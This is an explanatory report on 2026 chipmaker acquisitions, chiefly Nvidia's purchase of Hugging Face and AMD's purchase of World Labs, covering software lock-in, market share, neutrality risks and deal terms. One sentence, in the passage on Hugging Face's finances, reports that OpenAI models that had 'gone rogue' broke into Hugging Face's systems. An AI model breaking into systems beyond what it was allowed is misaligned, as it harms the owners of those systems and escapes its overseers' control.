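# Chipmakers Buying AI Software and Model Companies in 2026: AMD, World Labs and the Wider Pattern

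## How AI chips depend on the software and models above them

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia and AMD, two American companies, design accelerators and sell them to other businesses. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where people publish and download AI models, for $12.93 billion. That month AMD agreed to buy World Labs, a laboratory whose models work on three-dimensional scenes, for about $8.2 billion in stock. Both targets belong to the layers above the chip, which are the software, models and distribution services between an accelerator and its user. These layers affect chip sales because an accelerator is useless until software can run a model on it, and the same software may work well on one maker's chips but badly, or not at all, on another's.

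### One request, from the application to the chip

Suppose an insurance company has built an assistant that summarises claims. The assistant runs on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. An employee pastes in a forty-page file and asks for a summary.

The request first goes to the application, which the insurer wrote or bought from a software firm. The application mostly adds instructions to the file and sends both to a server. It still somewhat affects the choice of chip, because long documents need a lot of memory and a waiting employee needs a quick answer. If the insurer had paid for a closed model over the internet, the model's owner would have chosen the chip. Because the insurer downloaded a model instead, it chooses the chip itself or shares the choice with the cloud company that rents it the machines.

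The model is a set of files containing billions of numbers, called parameters, and a description of the operations that use them. A laboratory trained it and published it on a model hub such as Hugging Face. Its size limits which chips can run it. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The insurer needs an accelerator with more memory than that or has to split the model across several. A 4-bit version would take up about 35 gigabytes and so fit on a chip with less memory, but the arithmetic itself speeds up only on chips built to calculate with 4-bit numbers.

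Serving software loads the model and handles many people's requests at once. Common choices are the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang, and Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's 70 gigabytes from memory. A chip that reads 3.5 terabytes a second takes 0.02 seconds to do this, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second. If the serving software groups thirty requests together, one reading serves all thirty, and the same chip could approach 1,500 tokens a second in total. The real figure is lower because each request also needs its own stored intermediate results, known as the KV cache, which take up memory and time. Jon Peddie Research (2026), a consultancy that follows graphics and AI chips, reported that AMD, Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave had each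 bought a stake in the same maker of KV cache management software within a few months. A buyer who tests two accelerators is also testing the serving software, and a chip with poor software support will look slow whatever its specifications.

The compiler then turns the model's description into instructions for a particular chip. Say the model multiplies two tables of numbers, adds a third, and sets every negative result to zero. A simple program makes three passes and writes the results to memory after each one. A good compiler merges the passes and keeps the intermediate numbers on the chip, which avoids much of the traffic to and from memory. To do this well, it needs a detailed description of the hardware, so developers have to write and maintain part of the compiler separately for each family of chips. PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for writing models, includes a compiler.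 Google has one called XLA for its own chips, and Modular, a start-up that Qualcomm has bought, built one for chips from several makers.

The compiled program reaches the hardware through a platform, which is CUDA on Nvidia's chips and ROCm on AMD's. Each platform includes ready-made routines for common operations, tools for writing new ones, and software that places data in the chip's memory and starts the work. Nvidia supplies CUDA only for its own chips, and a program that calls CUDA directly will not run unmodified on an AMD accelerator. ROCm includes tools that translate much of this code, but a correctly translated program may still run slowly because its author tuned it for Nvidia's hardware. *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* (Singal, 2026) lists ROCm among the things AMD still needs to strengthen to compete with Nvidia.

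According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them. Because rivals share these suppliers, they have less room to pull ahead in manufacturing, so they compete on chip design, the supply they can secure, and software.

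### What it costs to change chips

A buyer comparing accelerators looks at price and speed, but also has to count the engineering needed to move working software to a different chip, which economists call a switching cost.

Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business news article about the competitors closing in on Nvidia, puts the price of a high-end Nvidia accelerator at about $30,000. If a rival offered the same useful output for 20% less, a buyer would save $6,000 a chip. If moving the software took ten engineers half a year at $300,000 a year each, the switch would cost $1.5 million and pay for itself at 250 chips. A company with 50 chips would lose money by switching, while one with 100,000 would save $600 million. The discount and engineering figures are invented, but over a wide range of values the engineering cost grows much more slowly than the number of chips, so it deters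 small buyers far more than the largest ones.

The delay from switching chips can hurt a company more than the wages spent on the switch. Huxiu's *世界模型赛道* (2026) estimates that a team moving its training code from CUDA to a Chinese accelerator faces months of retuning, while teams revise their models every few weeks or even days. The estimate is for companies that train world models, which represent an environment and predict how it looks or changes. Most of the software for training these models was developed on CUDA. Switching is easier for the insurer in the example because it only does inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. If the model is popular, the people who maintain the serving software have probably already made it work on AMD's chips.

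In November 2026, the week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that chips from AMD and other smaller rivals had begun to win over customers even before he left. But lower prices alone are unlikely to be enough. Shrish Pant, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Singal that "AMD can't win just by selling cheaper chips", because Nvidia had won its business customers with a whole ecosystem.

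The two companies' profits partly fit that view. Nvidia reported an adjusted gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products) of 75.0% for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. AMD (2026) reported 56% for its second quarter. Switching costs would let Nvidia charge more, but so would a chip shortage, even if customers could easily switch. Epoch AI reports that the heads of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, and Huxiu stresses how much of TSMC's advanced capacity Nvidia has secured.

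Research papers show more directly which chips programmers write for. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the papers that mention particular accelerators and projects 49,339 mentions for the year, based on counts up to 1 June. Nvidia's chips make up about 91% of the projected mentions. The count is a poor guide to which chips the whole industry uses, because the largest laboratories publish little of their best work and many papers that relied on rented services do not name the chip. It is better evidence of which chips academic and open-source code is written for, and later users often start from that code.

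### Who sells the accelerators

Servers with GPUs, the type of accelerator that Nvidia and AMD sell, brought in $87.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than half of all server revenue, according to the research firm IDC (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*). Estimates of Nvidia's share of the accelerator business range from about half to about 90%, largely because they measure different things.

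Estimates vary widely depending on whether they include custom chips. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm are merchant chipmakers, which sell their chips to anyone. A custom chip is an accelerator that a company designs mainly for its own data centres, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. Broadcom and Marvell fall between the two groups, supplying custom components and helping the big cloud companies develop their chips.

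Company accounts are the best guide to merchant chip sales. Nvidia (2026) reported data centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026, up 117% from a year earlier. This includes the switches and cables that connect chips. Epoch AI puts computing at 80 to 85% of the total in recent years, which would make it $71 billion to $76 billion here. Huxiu reports that AMD's data centre revenue was $6.7 billion in its latest quarter, including ordinary server processors as well as accelerators. The two companies' quarters do not cover exactly the same dates, but AMD must have earned less than a tenth of their combined accelerator revenue. Huxiu also gives Nvidia about 90% of the accelerator market, which makes sense as a share of merchant sales.

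It is much too high once custom chips count. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came second by number of chips, with Amazon, AMD and Huawei further behind. To add up such different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022:

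capacity = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. For most of the estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom. The estimates also rest on chip specifications, which can mislead. Epoch AI found in a November 2026 *Data Insights* entry that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

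Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November 2026, a modest fall from Epoch AI's figure of two-thirds if the two are comparable. Google's growth would help explain the fall. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that the total computing capacity of the TPUs shipped doubled. Martin (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*, names Nvidia, Google and Amazon as the companies with dominant positions, but not AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs.

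Software is also less of a problem for Google than for AMD. Google trains its own models, writes its own compiler and runs both in its own data centres, so the company that pays for moving a program to the TPU also gets the savings. AMD has to win over customers whose programs were written for CUDA. This difference is shrinking now that Google and Amazon have started to sell their chips to outsiders, whose software they must also support.

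In China, government policy has mattered more than switching costs. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips there, so many buyers had little choice but to do the engineering needed to switch. IDC put Nvidia's share of the Chinese data centre AI chip market at 34% and Huawei's at 28% in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia assumed no revenue from data centre computing in China in its forecast for the next quarter.

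### Purchases from late 2025 to December 2026

The first four rows of the table list merchant chipmakers' purchases of software and model companies, which are of most interest here. The last three list purchases of chip technology. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face was still pending at the end of October, when Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported that the US Department of Justice was reviewing how the deal could affect competition. A dash means that the row's source does not give a price.

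| Date | Buyer | Target | Layer | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nvidia | SchedMD | Cluster software | Undisclosed | Completed |
| September 2026 | Nvidia | Hugging Face | Model hub | $12.93 billion | Pending; under review on 29 October (Hess) |
| September 2026 | AMD | World Labs | Models | About $8.2 billion in stock | Closed 13 November 2026 |
| By October 2026 | Qualcomm | Modular | Compiler | — | Bought, according to Huxiu |
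| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | Accelerator | About $20 billion | Licence and transfer of staff |
| By October 2026 | Microchip | Hailo | Accelerator for devices | — | Bought, according to Jon Peddie Research |
| By October 2026 | Analog Devices | Alif Semiconductor | Processors for devices | $1.35 billion | Agreed, according to Jon Peddie Research |

The table excludes minority investments and purchases by companies that mainly use accelerators. It omits SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, which makes an AI coding assistant, because SpaceX is not a merchant chipmaker, although Huxiu groups that purchase with the deals by Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm.

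Nvidia's deal with Groq, a designer of inference accelerators, was larger than either of the September purchases and took an unusual form. In December 2025 Groq granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia with other senior staff, while Groq continued as a separate company. The technology included some software, because Groq's chips rely on a compiler that schedules each operation in advance, but the main result was another chip for Nvidia to sell. By October 2026 Jon Peddie Research was listing the Groq 3 LPX, an inference accelerator, beside Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform.

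## Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

The Groq deal gave Nvidia another chip to sell, but Hugging Face makes no chips. It runs a model hub and writes free software for downloading and using the models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the purchase on 3 September 2026. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gave the price as $12,930,300,000. He wrote that more than 200,000 companies used the site, and that more than 18 million people used it to share more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications.

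### The price and who receives it

Hugging Face's investors will receive about $11.9 billion of the $12.93 billion total, according to the Hong Kong public broadcaster RTHK (2026). The payments news site PYMNTS attributes the same figure to Reuters and adds that up to $1 billion in equity is for employees who move to Nvidia. In CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), an interview transcript from the day of the announcement, Huang confirmed a retention plan of about that size, while Delangue declined to comment. The total therefore includes pay for future work, and Nvidia will probably spend less if some of the staff leave early.

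Grebenchtchikova writes in *How the Nvidia-Hugging Face deal has opened Europe’s path* that the companies will likely complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it. The US Justice Department was looking into the deal by October.

Fortune (2026) puts Hugging Face's annualised revenue at roughly $150 million, which makes the price about 86 times revenue. That revenue averages $750 a year for each of the 200,000 companies on the site, though many of them probably pay nothing. One high-end Nvidia accelerator sells for about $30,000, as much as Hugging Face earns in a year from 40 companies at that average. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs, so it would recover the purchase price from about $17 billion of extra sales, or some 575,000 accelerators. That is a fifth of what its data centre business sold in the quarter to July 2026. This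 calculation leaves out the cost of running the site and the years Nvidia may have to wait for the sales. Even so, Nvidia could afford to bid more than a software company that had to earn the money back from subscriptions.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the software company Salesforce had earlier been interested in buying Hugging Face. Huang told CNBC that there were other bidders and that $12.9 billion was "what it took to close the deal", but he denied buying the company to keep it away from them. Delangue said he had gone to Huang first.

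Nvidia was already a shareholder, having invested in 2023 alongside Google and Salesforce in a funding round that valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion, about a third of the 2026 price. SiliconANGLE reports that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm also took part in that round, so some of Nvidia's money will go to its competitors. Hugging Face may have turned down a larger investment of $500 million from Nvidia earlier in 2026 to protect its independence, according to parsers.vc's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's $500M Bid*, but the site is a weak source for a claim of that size.

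### How a model reaches its user

The insurer from the previous section got its model from a repository on this site, which is a folder that keeps every earlier version of its contents. Along with the model's files, the laboratory had uploaded a documentation page called a model card. The card usually covers the model's licence, test results and best settings, and may also explain how to run the model on particular chips. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, by the Italian software company noze, gives the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose card had instructions for Huawei's Ascend accelerators from the day of release. Other users often make compressed copies of a popular model and publish them in their own repositories.

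The insurer's developers found the model by searching the site or browsing its lists of popular models. They then wrote a line of code containing the model's name, and Hugging Face's library downloaded the files. The library contacts huggingface.co by default, as noze found in its source code. A user can change the address through a setting called HF_ENDPOINT and download from a mirror, a copy of the files on another server.

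With the files on its own machines, the insurer can run the model without contacting Hugging Face again. It could also pay another company to host and run the model. According to a Fortune (2026) report from the week before the announcement, Hugging Face does some of this hosting itself, on Nvidia GPUs. For many models, it acts as a go-between. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* lists 18 services, including its own, that a customer can reach through one account. A customer's request goes to a Hugging Face server, which by default forwards it to the provider that generates the most tokens per second. Customers can instead ask for the cheapest provider, set an order of preference or name a provider in the request.

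### Where an owner could favour its own chips

Hugging Face alone decides how its search works and which models it features. Most models can run on several makers' chips, but some compressed copies use number formats that only certain chips handle quickly. If the site listed copies in Nvidia's 4-bit format first, a developer in a hurry would download one, test it on an AMD chip and conclude that the chip was slow. Nvidia also has more than 500 models on the site and could move those up the rankings too. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, considers gradual favoritism of this kind a greater risk than a ban on certain models. Users would struggle to prove it because rankings constantly change for ordinary reasons.

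Nvidia would have less control over the code that runs models on each chip. Asked about this on the day of the announcement, Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president for enterprise AI, said that model weights are just numbers and that they run on vLLM and SGLang, which already support the available accelerators (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, 2026). Hugging Face controls neither project, and AMD's engineers can contribute to both.

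Hugging Face maintains the libraries that many developers use before they use vLLM. Its staff decide which outside contributions to accept and which chips to test before each release. In April 2026, according to gentic.news, Hugging Face also opened a section of its site for sharing optimised GPU code. An owner could assign engineers to the Nvidia versions and leave the AMD versions to volunteers. A new model would then run well on Nvidia's chips on its first day and on AMD's some weeks later, even if no one had blocked AMD. AMD could close the gap by paying for the work itself, as it already does for much of ROCm.

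An owner could tilt the routing of paid inference more easily, because Hugging Face runs the server that chooses the provider. Suppose, with invented figures, that one provider runs a model on Nvidia chips at 220 tokens a second for 60 cents per million tokens, and another runs it on AMD chips at 200 tokens a second for 45 cents. The present rule picks the fastest provider, so every customer who keeps the default goes to the Nvidia-based one and pays a third more for a difference in speed that few would notice. That rule is not biased towards Nvidia, and it may well help Cerebras and Groq, which run models on chips of their own design and compete mainly on speed. But an owner that wanted a different result could change the default or measure speed on the kind of request that suits its own chips. Hugging Face adds nothing to the providers' prices, so an owner would profit from steering customers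 mainly by selling more chips to the favoured providers.

Outsiders can check some of this, because Hugging Face publishes price and speed figures for each provider where it has them, and its replies include the name of the provider that did the work. It is harder to see why the system chose that provider. In a thread on the company's forum, *Hugging face inference providers, inference through :cheapest variant does not work correctly*, a user reported requesting the cheapest provider but repeatedly getting Fireworks. Someone replying unofficially guessed that the system was skipping another provider, Hyperbolic, perhaps because it was unavailable or because of the user's account settings. Customers would see much the same result if Hugging Face deliberately excluded a provider.

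Ownership would also give Nvidia access to Hugging Face's usage data. Anyone can see how often users download a model, but Hugging Face can also see which accounts download it and what else they use. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra says Nvidia would learn which models, datasets and model designs were gaining ground "weeks before they hit mainstream tech news". Gartner's *First Take* (2026) advises companies that build AI products to assume that their download records will become Nvidia's asset.

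A few weeks' notice is enough time for Nvidia to tune CUDA for a new type of model before AMD knows that the model matters, or to send a salesperson to a company that has just downloaded a large model. It would help little with chip design, which takes years. RTHK suggests that Nvidia could also use the information to help its own models catch up with those of the leading American and Chinese laboratories. The routing service could be the most revealing source for a chipmaker, because its records would show how much work each provider receives, including providers that use competing chips. Hugging Face sees much less of what happens after a download, since a model running on the insurer's own machines need not send data back.

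The table sets out who controls each step and what a user who dislikes a change could do.

| Step | What an owner could change | Who controls it | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a model | Order of results, featured models | Hugging Face | Go straight to a known model, or use another hub |
| Downloading it | Default address, access to files | Hugging Face, though the library is open source | Change one setting and use a mirror |
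| Running it on one's own chips | Which chips get tested and optimised code first | Hugging Face for its own libraries; vLLM, SGLang and chipmakers for theirs | Use other software, or copy and change the code |
| Paying for hosted inference | Default provider, list of providers | Hugging Face | Name a provider, or buy from it directly |
| Usage data | Who sees it and for what purpose | Hugging Face | Download less often, through a mirror |

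noze warns that companies mirroring a model by copying only its parameter files miss the model card, which contains settings and instructions for each chip. They also miss the compressed copies, which are in other people's repositories. The parameter files are easy to store, since ten models of 70 gigabytes each fit on one ordinary disk.

### What Nvidia has promised

Huang promised to keep Hugging Face open to everyone who works with AI. He said developers would still choose their own models, frameworks, clouds, inference providers and computing platforms, and would not need Nvidia's chips to build on the site or deploy models through it. The site would also keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and multiple clouds and accelerators. Delangue told CNBC that all three founders would stay and that Hugging Face would run as an independent and neutral platform inside Nvidia.

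Nvidia would clearly break these promises if it refused to host a model because it came from a competitor, or dropped a provider for using AMD's chips. It would also break them if it offered a hosted service that accepted only models prepared for Nvidia hardware, or removed the option to name a provider.

The subtler methods would be harder to call a breach. Huang promised developers a choice, and they would still have one if the default changed. He promised continued support for multiple accelerators, which Nvidia could provide while always putting its own chips first. He made no promise about search rankings or who at Nvidia may look at usage data, and he did not say how long the commitments would last. He made them in a blog post, so users would have little means of enforcing them. Regulators could turn them into binding conditions, and in *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies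 US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects the openness pledge to be central to the reviews.

Two commentators have proposed tests that anyone can run. Zeus Kerravala, the analyst who wrote the SiliconANGLE article on open models, would check whether model cards still give full weight to optimisation for other chips, whether rival chipmakers get equal treatment in the documentation, and whether Hugging Face's own team still decides the site's policies. noze would check the code to see whether the mirror setting still works, the libraries can still use the same interface to the site, and model cards still accept instructions for any company's accelerators.

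None of these tests would catch a change in search rankings or a misuse of data. They also need a baseline from before the sale, because the site already had long-standing ties to Nvidia. In 2023, the two companies announced a partnership that included a planned service for training models on Nvidia's cloud, and Huang said in Nvidia's announcement that Nvidia's computing was "just a click away" for Hugging Face's users. A link to Nvidia's cloud would therefore be weak evidence that the sale had changed the site. A more useful record would compare how many days new models took to run properly on AMD's chips before the purchase with how many they take afterwards, though a longer delay might be AMD's own fault.

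### The argument about money

Supporters of the deal say that Hugging Face had too little money for its job. It has to store millions of models, pay for the traffic when people download them and scan uploads for malicious code, all on revenue of about $150 million a year. Kerravala calls this a structural problem and thinks the improvements Nvidia plans to fund, such as better reliability, safety and model evaluation, address the complaints businesses have when they try to use open models. Delangue wants Hugging Face to grow from 18 million users to 100 million in the next few years.

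Axios reports that OpenAI models that had "gone rogue" broke into Hugging Face's systems not long before the sale. Delangue told CNBC that his company could not defend itself with closed models and had to use open ones. That is a good argument for having open models, but it does not explain why a chipmaker should own the platform that distributes them. Hugging Face could have raised money and stayed independent, and Huang said his first reaction was to wish it would.

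Nvidia has a strong reason to pay for open models. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, estimates in Axios that seven companies supply about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and several of them are developing their own chips. If good models are free, more businesses can afford to run AI themselves, and they can spend the money they save on hardware. Ellerbroek says the aim is "to commoditize other layers of the AI technology stack". Fortune similarly says that people who download a model from Hugging Face usually run it on Nvidia's GPUs.

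Huang told CNBC that cloud companies account for only half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the rest. That is hard to reconcile with Ellerbroek's estimate that seven customers supply 70% of revenue. If cloud companies supply only 50%, at least a fifth of revenue must come from large customers outside the cloud group. On Ellerbroek's list, those are Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the last two make their money from closed models. Open models therefore probably account for less of Nvidia's business than Huang suggested, though they may still be its fastest-growing part.

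An interest in open models is different from an interest in neutrality. Nvidia gains when an insurer downloads a free model instead of renting a closed one, and gains more if the insurer runs that model on Nvidia's chips. MindStudio draws the same distinction.

### Developers and the option to leave

Some developers objected to Nvidia as the buyer regardless of what it promised. In *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face*, a post on Hugging Face's own site, the developer NitrAI called the deal "deeply unsettling". NitrAI had valued Hugging Face as a neutral place to build and test a model on any chip, without pressure to use one company's official tools.

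Delangue replied to such worries that "everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it", meaning anyone can copy the code and develop it separately. Kerravala considers this threat stronger than any promise. He argues that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for developers' trust and would lose it as soon as the site began to favour Nvidia's chips. According to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, Boitano similarly told reporters that the company could attract more developers only if they trusted it to let them run their models anywhere.

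If Hugging Face stopped accepting AMD's code, AMD could publish its own version of the libraries within days. The site would be harder to replace because its value comes from the people already using it. Laboratories publish their models there to reach users, who come because the models are there. A competitor would have to persuade both groups to move at once and pay for the storage and traffic that strained Hugging Face's own budget. MindStudio says the alternative people mention most often is ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba backs, but American companies that worry about depending on Nvidia may also be reluctant to depend on Alibaba.

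Users also may not punish Nvidia if Hugging Face slowly comes to favour its chips. Most of them run their models on those chips, so the site would work a little better for them. The change would hurt the minority who use AMD, Huawei or custom chips, and anyone who might have switched later. An abrupt change, such as a fee for downloads, would anger everybody and could drive many users away, but slow neglect of other chips probably would not.

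Other doubts are about management. Fierce Network quotes David Linthicum, the founder of Linthicum Research, who fears that the two companies' cultures are too different. Jason Andersen of Moor Insights and Strategy asked how Nvidia would build a business around models and data other people own.

### European reactions

Hugging Face is a French-American company. Ossowski writes in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* that its founders are French and half of its employees work in Paris. Ossowski expects the deal to worry regulators in Brussels because of its size and Europe's wish to depend less on foreign technology. Techzine, a European technology publication, reported that several observers doubted whether Hugging Face could remain a neutral hub when its owner also sold most of the GPUs.

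Ossowski nevertheless sees a possible benefit. European companies and governments that cannot afford to train a leading model can adapt an open one to their own language or laws and run it on their own machines, where no foreign supplier sees the data. Grebenchtchikova, an independent consultant in finance and AI, calls the purchase a huge win for the EU for related reasons. Delangue promised CNBC that Hugging Face and Nvidia would help any country to build and own its AI. Asked about competition law on the press call, he said that power in AI was already concentrated in the companies that sell closed models and that a stronger Hugging Face would spread it out.

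This answer addresses only one kind of dependence. A French ministry that runs an open model no longer needs OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would now get both the model and, most likely, the chips through Nvidia. It would still be better off than a customer of a closed service, because Nvidia cannot take back files the ministry has already downloaded. But it would need Hugging Face again for the next model and for corrections to the current one. The firm noze, which installs open models for clients that want to keep their data in-house, advises them to keep local copies of the models they rely on, record the exact versions, and verify the files. It now treats an internal mirror as part of what it delivers.

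## The price, history and motive of AMD's World Labs purchase

AMD announced and completed its purchase of World Labs while Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face was still awaiting regulatory approval. AMD paid about $8.2 billion, all in new shares, which was a little under two thirds of what Nvidia had agreed to pay for Hugging Face. World Labs, which AMD already partly owned, had a famous founder, about 70 employees and no published revenue.

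### From investor to owner

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, founded World Labs at the start of 2024 with Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall. Li is best known for ImageNet, a large image database that researchers used to train and test object-recognition programs. Fortune's profile *Fei-Fei Li* puts the company's initial funding at $230 million and names Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures as the lead investors.

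AMD's venture capital arm, AMD Ventures, said in a March post, *Investing in World Labs* (AMD, 2026), that it first invested in the company during its Series B, a funding round that normally comes after a seed round and a Series A. The post doesn't give the date or amount of that investment.

The two companies' engineers began working together in 2025. World Labs (2026) called this a "deep technical partnership" and said it started with training models and making them run efficiently on AMD's GPUs. In January 2026 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, brought Li on stage at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that they demonstrated Marble, World Labs' program for generating 3D scenes, on AMD chips (张, 2026).

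World Labs raised $1 billion in February. The investors included AMD, Nvidia, Autodesk, Emerson Collective, Fidelity and Sea (Dina, 2026, *AMD agrees to buy Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs for $8.2bn in stock*). Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on the round, lists the same investors. In a March post, AMD wrote that World Labs would expand its computing on AMD's Instinct GPUs, and that AMD would help it optimise its programs and find customers. By spring, AMD already had a leading laboratory using its chips, regular contact between the two companies' engineers and a share of any profit, so it must have wanted something more from the $8.2 billion purchase.

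World Labs did not appear to be preparing for a sale. By late July it had acquired SceniX, which gave it simulation technology for training robots. In September it released Atlas, a model that predicts what a scene would look like from a new camera position.

AMD and World Labs signed their agreement on Saturday, 26 September, and announced it the following Monday. Li became an executive vice president of AMD and its chief scientist, reporting directly to Su. Johnson and Mildenhall continue to lead the World Labs team with Li, and the team continues its research on models.

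The companies had expected to close the deal by the end of the year. They closed it on 13 November, 46 days after the announcement, and AMD announced the completion on 16 November. While the deal was pending, Su visited South Korea, where she met the heads of Samsung's chip division and SK hynix, as well as 13 Korean AI chip and software companies. 권 (2026), in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*, reports industry speculation that she went partly to discuss robots and other "physical AI" with Korean partners, though nobody has published a concrete plan. 张 writes that the acquisition is AMD's second largest, after its 2022 purchase of the chip designer Xilinx.

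### Whether Lisa Su was an investor herself

In her post about the sale, Li described Su as a great friend and an early investor in World Labs, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*. Taken literally, this means Su would have agreed the price as AMD's chief executive and received part of it as a World Labs shareholder. Huxiu reports that some people saw the purchase as a way to channel money to insiders.

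When Li called Su an early investor, Li most likely meant AMD, which is the investor on record and put money in twice. People often credit a chief executive with a company's investment, and Li and Su had dealt with each other in person throughout. "Early" is slightly odd for an investor who joined at the Series B, but World Labs was less than three years old. None of the accounts of Li's post gives the size of a personal holding or explains how Su came to have one.

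If Su did own shares, that should become public, because US securities rules require a listed company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which one of its executives has a material interest. AMD would normally do this in the proxy statement it sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, and the next one is due in spring 2027.

AMD's own stake raises a milder concern. AMD has already invested in World Labs twice, and its chief executive has shared a stage with the founder, so it is not a detached judge of the price. But existing shareholders usually know a private company's finances better than an outside bidder does.

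### How AMD set the number of shares

The agreement fixed the value of the payment in dollars and left the number of shares open until just before closing. As Huxiu describes the terms, the calculation was:

shares issued = agreed value ÷ average AMD share price over ten trading days

Each day's price was itself an average, weighted by the number of shares traded at each price. The ten-day period ended on the second trading day before closing. The deal closed on Friday 13 November, so the period ran from 29 October to 11 November.

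AMD reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had issued 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' owners. Dividing $8.2 billion by that number gives $547.46 a share, though the true figure could be anywhere from about $544 to $551 because the $8.2 billion is rounded.

The formula held the dollar value of the deal steady, so movements in AMD's share price changed only the number of shares. Huxiu wrote before the closing that every such movement was changing the deal's real price, which is true only of the number of shares. The table compares the World Labs terms with a promise of a fixed 15 million shares.

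| Average AMD share price | Shares needed to pay $8.2 billion | Value of a fixed 15 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| $450 | 18.2 million | $6.75 billion |
| $547 | 15.0 million | $8.2 billion |
| $650 | 12.6 million | $9.75 billion |

In the Xilinx deal, AMD promised a fixed number of its own shares for each Xilinx share. That payment was worth $35 billion when the companies announced the deal in October 2020. AMD's share price then rose sharply, and the payment was worth about $50 billion by the closing in February 2022. Xilinx's owners gained from the rise and would have lost from a fall. World Labs' owners had little exposure to changes in AMD's share price until the last two weeks. AMD's existing shareholders took that risk instead, because a lower price would have forced AMD to issue more shares, which would have reduced their stake in the company.

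That risk was small. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, which takes effect in stages as OpenAI and its partners buy AMD's GPUs (AMD, 2025). HotHardware's *AMD Inks Huge Instinct AI Chip Deal With OpenAI* describes this as a 10% stake, which implies that AMD had roughly 1.6 billion shares. The World Labs purchase therefore increased AMD's share count by a little under 1%. OpenAI could receive more than ten times as many shares as World Labs' owners did.

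### Checking the $547 against the market

The same rough share count can be used to check the ten-day average of $547 a share, which would value AMD at about $875 billion. On the day of the announcement, Fortune ran an article about AMD's trillion-dollar market value, which would mean about $625 a share. On these figures, the ten-day average was about an eighth lower than the September price.

A gap of that size is plausible because AMD's share price was moving so much. According to Yicai headlines, it jumped after AMD published strong results on 3 November and forecast revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027, then rose by more than 13% on 9 November. If the price climbed that far during the ten days, it must have started well below its later level.

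The check is too coarse to detect an error of a few per cent, and the $547 average may be too high for two reasons. First, AMD would not issue shares to itself for the part of World Labs it already owned. If the $8.2 billion is the value of the whole company and AMD held a hypothetical 5%, the new shares paid for only $7.79 billion, at an average price of $520. Second, AMD may have included employee stock awards in the headline value but planned to hand over those shares later. Nvidia's price for Hugging Face includes up to $1 billion for staff who stay, but neither Oreskovic nor 张 gives such a figure for World Labs.

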